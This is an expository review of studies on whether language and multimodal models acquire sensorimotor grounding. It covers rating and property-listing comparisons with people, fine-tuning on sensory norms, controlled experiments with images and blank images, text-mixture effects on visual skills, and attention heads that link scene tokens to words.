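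Xu and colleagues had four models rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. For each quality, they correlated a model's ratings with those of individual people, and compared these correlations with those between pairs of people. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

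| Kind of quality | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The text-only models never reached this standard on a sensory or motor quality. Neither did Gemini, despite its training on images, so all six successes came from GPT-4. The standard is also fairly lenient, because an average of many people's ratings usually predicts one person's ratings better than another individual's ratings do, and a model trained on text from millions of people may produce something close to an average.

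Xu and colleagues found some evidence that images helped. The more closely people's ratings of a quality followed their visual ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 qualities, compared with 26% for Gemini over PaLM 2.

However, seeing images wasn't the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and their developer hasn't disclosed enough about their training to separate the effect of images from that of model size, training text or human feedback. GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which images are unlikely to explain because people's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their visual ones. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was 0.05 below.

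Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4, and they take this as support for their finding that models handle sensory and motor qualities less well. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also suggests that better training on text can achieve much of what they attribute to images.

The weakness on motor qualities is more consistent. Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between words in models and in people. The OpenAI models' agreement with people was about 0.02 lower for sensory qualities than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor qualities. For the Google models, both drops exceeded 0.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about the movements involved in an action, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right,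 more detailed descriptions of movements should help.

### What a sensory rating measures

Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, but the models replied that they had no body. The researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience those things, which a model can answer from knowledge about people, without any experience of its own.

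Blind people can do the same. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how much people experience 100 things through each sense. Most of the blind participants had been blind since birth or the age of one. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind participants' average rating for vision was 4.09 and the sighted participants' was 4.36, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

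The two groups agreed less about which things were most visual than about touch or smell. The correlation between their average ratings for each word was 0.55 for vision, 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell. Blind people gave perfume a visual rating of 2.12 and sighted people gave it 3.47, perhaps because blind people know less about how the bottles look. Blind people also gave higher ratings for touch overall, so their own experience seems to have influenced their answers even though the question was about people in general.

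Ratings can reveal gaps in what someone knows about an experience, but good ratings don't show that the person has had it. Likewise, if GPT-4 rates lemons as people do, it has learned something about how people experience lemons, but this doesn't give it sensorimotor grounding.

### Asking for a rating and asking for a list

Rating questions specify which quality the model should consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) instead asked 21 models to list whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

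In their main experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues had each model list four properties for each of 293 nouns and repeat the task ten times. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: perception and action, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether the nouns that most often led people to mention emotions, for example, also did so for the models. They calculated this correlation for each category and averaged the four correlations.

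| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 abstract words, with different categories | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 qualities | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing properties, the models relied more on verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less. They mentioned perception and action about as often as people, but did so for different words. Larger models were better at rating but no more humanlike on the main listing task. The models' lists were more similar to one another than to people's lists.

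When people instead of a model sorted the answers of three leading models, the correlations changed by only 0.014 on average, so using a model to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap. Translation may have contributed, since the people in the main experiment responded to German words and the models received English translations. But the gap was about as large in the second listing experiment, for which Chlapanis and colleagues mention no translation.

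The ceiling of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation because it compares averages from two groups of people, and any one person's list would match the group far less closely. Averaging ten runs of one model is not the same as averaging answers from ten people with different lives. This may account for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the models consistently favoured verbal associations.

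The models probably did better at rating than at listing because a rating prompt names the connection to judge, such as how strongly "art" relates to emotion. To make a list, a model has to choose from everything it could say about art. People can draw on their own memories, while a model produces likely text, which for an abstract word often consists of related words. Training models to give neutral, informative answers may strengthen this tendency.

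Chlapanis and colleagues also examined Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features easier to interpret. They found features related to perception, internal states and social matters. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore had some of the relevant information but didn't use it as people do when listing properties.

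The difference between 0.37 and 0.76 probably overstates how much the type of question matters, because the two tasks also used different words. The rating task included concrete nouns as well as abstract ones, and obvious contrasts, such as "thunder" relating more to sound than "theory" does, raise the correlation. Asking for both lists and ratings of the same words would give a better comparison.

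The three models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, can all process images, so the gap can't be due to text-only training alone either. The models may lack experiences that pictures don't provide, such as feeling anxious, or their later training may have taught them to answer in a different style.

Training on images doesn't necessarily make a model use language as people do, either. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* reports that such models were sensitive to colour and shape when a sentence implied them without stating them, but not to size, orientation or volume. A sentence about an egg in a frying pan, for instance, implies a different shape from one about an egg in its carton.

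### Teaching a model to rate like people

If a model's sensory ratings are poor, researchers can train it on human ones. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ratings of 2,358 English words for the six senses and five types of action in the Lancaster Norms. They trained another copy on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses. They tested both copies on 1,572 words kept out of training.

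Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings of English words had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. The table shows how closely the distances between words in each model's ratings matched those in people's ratings.

| Model | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuned on English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
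| Fine-tuned on Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The test words were new, so the models can't have memorised these answers. Training in one language also helped in the other. The Dutch copy had trained only on sensory ratings, but it also improved on motor qualities, from 0.105 to 0.345.

The improvement depended heavily on the type of training task. Wu and colleagues trained a third copy on multiple-choice questions about perception. On 5 of the 11 qualities, its ratings were no better than the original model's. If the questions had given the model a general understanding of sensory experience, we'd expect its ratings to have improved on more of the qualities.

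Wu and colleagues describe the models trained on ratings as having more embodied, grounded representations, but the models may instead have learned to imitate the raters. A model couldn't learn what each of 1,572 other words looks, sounds or feels like from about 26,000 numbers alone. It must have learned most of that from its earlier training, and fine-tuning probably taught it which parts of that information the raters relied on. This would still be a real improvement, and it fits the finding that models encode more about sensory and emotional qualities than their lists suggest.

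But fine-tuning gave the model no new contact with the things it rated. A blind person taught how sighted people rate perfume bottles would learn something about the bottles without seeing them. By this standard, the training improved the model's knowledge of human experience without adding sensorimotor grounding.

Referential grounding is a separate question. Cojocariu objects that human feedback connects a model to the world only through its raters, and this objection seems especially strong here because the training rewards only agreement with raters.

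An experimenter could test whether the model learned more than how to imitate raters by asking it questions whose answers don't depend on opinion. For example, could someone identify an object by touch inside a closed bag, or lift it with one hand? People could try each task and record what happened. If training on ratings also improved the model's answers to these questions, the model would have learned something useful about the objects.

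## Measuring what images and surroundings add in training

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 can't show how much images add, because the two models also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Most pairs of commercial models have the same problem.

A cleaner test is to train two models from scratch with the same network, text and number of steps, and give pictures to only one of them. But pictures on the web usually come with captions, so a model given both is trained on more text than a model given neither. To measure what the pictures add, an experimenter has to give both models the captions.

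### Replacing pictures with blanks

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and gave some of them up to 75 billion more tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The extra data made little difference on ordinary language tests, but the larger models trained on it did better on spatial questions asked entirely in words. Because the extra data included text as well as pictures, the pictures may not have caused the improvement.

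The same team addressed this a few months later in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on the same captions in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures, cut into patches and converted into vectors, while the other received the same blank vector in place of every patch. They trained both models only to predict text. The six pairs ranged from 71 million to 3 billion weights per model, counting only those active for any one token.

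Pictures hardly affected how well the models predicted plain text, and average scores on 15 language tests were about the same. Spatial reasoning differed more, although all the questions were in words:

| Test | Model size | With pictures | With blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spatial tests | 71 million | 15.41% | 15.10% |
| All spatial tests | 3 billion | 44.25% | 39.87% |
| Planning how to rearrange blocks | 3 billion | 27.6% | 21.0% |

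Most of this ability came from text. Without pictures, the largest model scored almost 25 points higher than the smallest. Pictures added 4.4 points at the largest size, only about 1.2 points at the two sizes just below, and nothing at one of the six sizes. Each size had only one pair of models, so some of this unevenness may be chance.

Pictures helped most consistently with locating objects, following routes and planning. Averaged over the training of the largest pair of models, the benefit was 2.9, 3.0 and 5.2 points respectively. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, it was within 0.6 points of zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks require a model to keep track of an arrangement as it changes, while a model can often solve the others from stated rules or from facts that people write down.

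Training on pictures also didn't teach the model to avoid impossible steps in the block problems. Compared with the blank model, the model trained on pictures produced fewer legal plans that missed the goal (523 against 1,121) but more plans with an impossible step (882 against 427). In many of these, the model tried to pick up a block with another block on top of it.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Adding text to the training data consistently improved the images that models generated, while adding visual data had little effect on language. The researchers tested this by training models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of multimodal data.

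### Keeping the pictures fixed and changing the text

Han and colleagues instead varied the text that models learned from, then gave every model the same visual training. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using models with 340 million to 13 billion weights and text from 16 sources, including code, law, literature and food.

After pretraining the language model on text, the researchers attached a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. They trained a small connector between the encoder and the language model on a million captioned images, then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which came with images. They tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

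The models had therefore seen images before anyone measured their visual abilities, and a good score might come entirely from the visual training. To check this, Han and colleagues also gave the visual training to networks with no language pretraining. Scores generally rose above those of these networks as the amount of pretraining text increased, so text contributed something that the visual training didn't. But some of the improvement must come from understanding the questions, since a network without pretraining also has to learn English from the visual training. Comparing models trained on equal amounts of different text avoids this problem.

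Han and colleagues made that comparison with models of 3 billion weights, each trained on 30 billion tokens from one source. On tests that involve counting objects or judging depth, the best models were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food. Models trained on general web text were best at recognising what is in a picture and at reading text in images.

They then varied the proportions of text in the training mixture. Increasing the share of reasoning text, meaning code, mathematics and science, improved average visual scores until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Small amounts of text describing how things look also helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. A language model that sorted the training text found visual content in only 3.7% of the code, compared with 26.9% of the web text, so code must have helped in some other way.

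The mixture had only a small effect, however. The best one tested had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description and scored 32.7% on average, while the worst scored 30.7%. With reasoning text held at 60%, the average was 31.9% with 5% visual description and 31.6% with 30%. All the experiments used the same random seed, so a difference of less than a point could easily be chance.

Han and colleagues think that code and mathematics teach a general ability to reason that models can apply to pictures. As evidence, they asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. Raising the share of code reasoning in the training text from 0% to 100% increased the proportion of sound explanations from 4.5% to 9.5%, so more than 90% were still unsound. The explanations also became about six times as long, which may just reflect the style of the training text.

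### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two largely separate visual abilities, one for perceiving what is in an image and one for reasoning about it. Across 105 models, scores for general recognition correlated at 0.37 with scores for reading text and charts, and scores on knowledge questions correlated at 0.33 with scores on counting and spatial tasks. Correlations between the perception tests and the reasoning tests were close to zero or slightly negative. But 0.37 and 0.33 are low for tests that supposedly measure the same ability.

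Changing the vision encoder gave better evidence. More reasoning text improved scores on reasoning-heavy tests similarly with each of three encoders, while perception results varied by encoder.

In another experiment, removing perception examples from the visual training hurt perception badly, while removing reasoning examples had only modest effects. Han and colleagues infer that models acquire perception mainly from visual training and reasoning mainly from text. However, the first removal took away three times as many examples (1.8 million versus 0.6 million).

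This is fairly close to the test that Harnad's position suggests, attaching a camera to a model trained on text. Training on text clearly helped the model reason about visual input. It helped less predictably with recognition, which Harnad thinks requires direct grounding, but varied web text did improve recognition, especially of objects that took up little of the picture.

### Answering without looking

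A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the question alone. Han and colleagues explored this with blind visual instruction tuning. Before the normal visual training, they trained two models on the same kind of questions and answers with the pictures removed. Both models had 7 billion parameters and were already trained on a trillion tokens of text.

The extra stage raised the models' overall scores on visual tests from 37.3% to 38.2% and from 38.6% to 39.6%. Scores on knowledge questions rose by about 2 points, but scores for reading text and charts fell by about 1 point. Learning the question format early may explain some of the improvement. The lower chart scores suggest that the models also learned to rely on what they already knew, which helps little when the answer is a number printed in the image.

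Han and colleagues also gave commercial models questions about an image without attaching one. GPT-5 Thinking chose "a person's arm" when asked which of four things was visible. Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that there was no image. These models date from 2025, and the prompts demanded a direct answer, but the problem affects any visual test. Experimenters should run the test once without the pictures and use that score, rather than chance, as the baseline.

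### One token for the scene and another for speech

Children hear many words while looking at the things those words refer to. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, modeled this situation on a small scale with transcripts of children and adults talking, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two tokens, one for the notes (a scene token) and one for speech. If a note records that a child takes a book and the mother then says "a book", the network receives a scene token for the first "book" and an unrelated speech token for the second. It has to learn during training that the two go together.

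To test this, Wu and colleagues showed a network a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". They compared the probability of the speech token for "book" with its probability when the note mentioned something else, such as a toy. The difference in logarithms is the grounding information gain:

G(v) = average of [log P(v in speech | c, v in scene) − log P(v in speech | c, u in scene)]

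Here v is the word, c is the rest of the context, and u is a different object. Wu and colleagues averaged over 10 contexts and 99 other objects for each of 100 nouns.

Suppose a network gives "book" a probability of 0.20 when the scene contains a book, 0.05 when it contains a toy and 0.02 when it contains a cup. With natural logarithms, the gain is log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 against the toy and log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 against the cup, for an average of 1.84. If a network gives "book" the same probability after "I love this" whatever the scene contains, its gain is zero.

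Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch. The gain grew steadily in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It barely grew in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary and can't look up an earlier token. To benefit from the surroundings in its training data, a network therefore needed a way to retrieve them.

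A network could get a positive gain just by learning which tokens tend to occur together. Early in training, words whose two tokens had appeared together more often had larger gains. This relationship later weakened in Transformers and Mamba-2 while the gains kept growing, so Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain them. The evidence is suggestive, but there may be a simpler explanation. The network may have learned every pair from co-occurrence, and frequency would stop predicting the gain once the network had seen even the rarer pairs often enough to learn them.

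They also found that in a 12-layer Transformer, certain attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, carry information from the scene token to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. About seven of these "aggregate heads" were active in a typical test. Switching them off raised surprisal, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, from 4.77 to 5.62, equivalent to multiplying that probability by about 0.43. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76. The aggregate heads resemble the copying circuits that continue a walk on a grid of words, except that the network finds one token and produces a different one.

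### When the scene is already in words

The obvious objection to this experiment is that its scene consists of annotations. Someone watched the child, divided what was happening into objects and actions, and wrote down their names. The network only had to match one vocabulary to another, which Harnad's learner could do while still only moving from symbol to symbol. Wu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the experiment can naturally be viewed as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected to one another.

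They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A vision encoder trained only on images converted each photograph into vectors, so no captions had shaped the visual input. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator redrew the part of the photograph that contained the object. The gain was smaller, but it again grew during training, and its relationship with co-occurrence again weakened. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

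The replication answers much of the objection, because the network had to link words to visual features that nobody had named for it. It doesn't show that the network could name objects well, since a surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the correct word. The replication also leaves open Coelho Mollo and Millière's question of what connects an inner image to the world.

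### Adding vision to a finished language model

Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching a vision encoder to a finished text model and training it further. Researchers can then compare the two models, but they don't match as closely as the pairs in *More Than Seeing*, because the vision-language model has had more training of every kind.

In earlier comparisons of such pairs, visual training improved some models' performance on language tests but more often made it worse. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, looked for a more specific effect, on knowledge of categories. They turned annotated images into written descriptions and asked questions that named a broader category. For example, if the description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether the scene contained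 any mammals. To get credit, a model also had to answer correctly when each of four unrelated categories, such as fruit, replaced the right one.

The vision-trained model did better in six of seven pairs, although neither model saw a picture during the test. Most of the vision-trained models scored around chance without the description, so they hadn't memorised the answers. They also didn't seem to know more about categories. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, most pairs scored about the same, and the similarities among category words inside the two models in each pair were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99.

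Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training improved how the models used their knowledge of categories and left the knowledge itself largely unchanged. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the vision-trained model distinguished more clearly between questions with a correct category and questions with a wrong one. It also did better on categories whose members look alike, which suggests that the pictures contributed. They acknowledge that this evidence is not causal. The visual training also included a lot of practice at answering questions, which could have helped by itself. Repeating that training with blank pictures would separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the practice.

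*A failure of Imagination* (2026) found no such benefit on problems that a person might solve by picturing them. The researchers used tasks that could be presented in words or as an image, and that were much easier as an image. The usual visual training, as in Qwen 2.5-VL and Pixtral, didn't make the underlying language models meaningfully better at the worded version. Probes found some visual structure in the text-only models too, and the vision-trained models' representations were typically no better. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, did lead to some improvement.

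*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes removing a direction associated with vision-and-language training from models' activations. The models then got worse at spatial tasks in words but not at logical ones, so they had been using that direction to reason about text. This result is compatible with the one in *More Than Seeing*, despite seeming to contradict it, because a model can come to depend on a new representation without improving. The timing of the pictures may also matter, since the models in *More Than Seeing* had them from the start of training.

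### Drawing a sentence before reasoning about it

A system can also turn text into a picture when it answers. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on entailment. An image generator drew the first sentence of each sentence pair, and GPT-4o used the picture to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or could be either true or false.

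On pairs chosen to exclude giveaway wording, this method was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o reading both sentences. The method did worst on the undecided cases, where it was right 42.8% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. A sentence can describe three men standing by the water, but a picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea. Entailment depends on all the situations that fit the first sentence, and a picture shows just one of them. Drawing five pictures didn't solve this, because the generator tended to make the same choice each time.

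The image method did better on sentences with misleading word order. For example, "The girl who greets the dog laughs" ends with "the dog laughs", although the dog isn't laughing. On 200 such pairs, the method scored 85.0%, while RoBERTa, a text model fine-tuned for entailment, scored 65.5%. Most of the method's errors came from faulty drawings. But RoBERTa is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, and Ignatev and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's score on these pairs from the words alone. Their results therefore don't show that drawing a sentence works better than using its text alone.

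### Training on pictures of pages

Text also has a visual form, which developers usually discard. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training four existing models on scientific PDFs. One copy of each model learned from text extracted from the pages by software. Another received images of the same pages, split into patches, and learned to predict the features of the next patch. Both copies also trained on the same ordinary text and were then fine-tuned in the same way.

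The table shows their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions in words.

| Model | Without the PDFs | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.84 | 76.24 | 79.29 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.06 | 74.94 | 77.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.46 | 30.24 | 33.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.71 | 43.88 | 47.10 |

Every model scored best when trained on page images, even though these used about 20 billion tokens and the extracted text used 80 billion. Page images also did better on three other reasoning tests, often by a smaller margin. The advantage was largest on material with many figures, equations and tables, and disappeared on mostly plain text.

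Zhang and colleagues think that extracting the text loses information that the page images preserve, such as the layout of an equation or a diagram. This is a good reason to train on page images, but only loosely connected to grounding. A page about coconuts is mostly words, so training on an image of it doesn't show the model a coconut unless the page includes a photograph. The two copies also had different training tasks, so predicting patches may itself have helped. Training both copies on pages of plain prose, where extraction loses almost nothing, would show whether it did.
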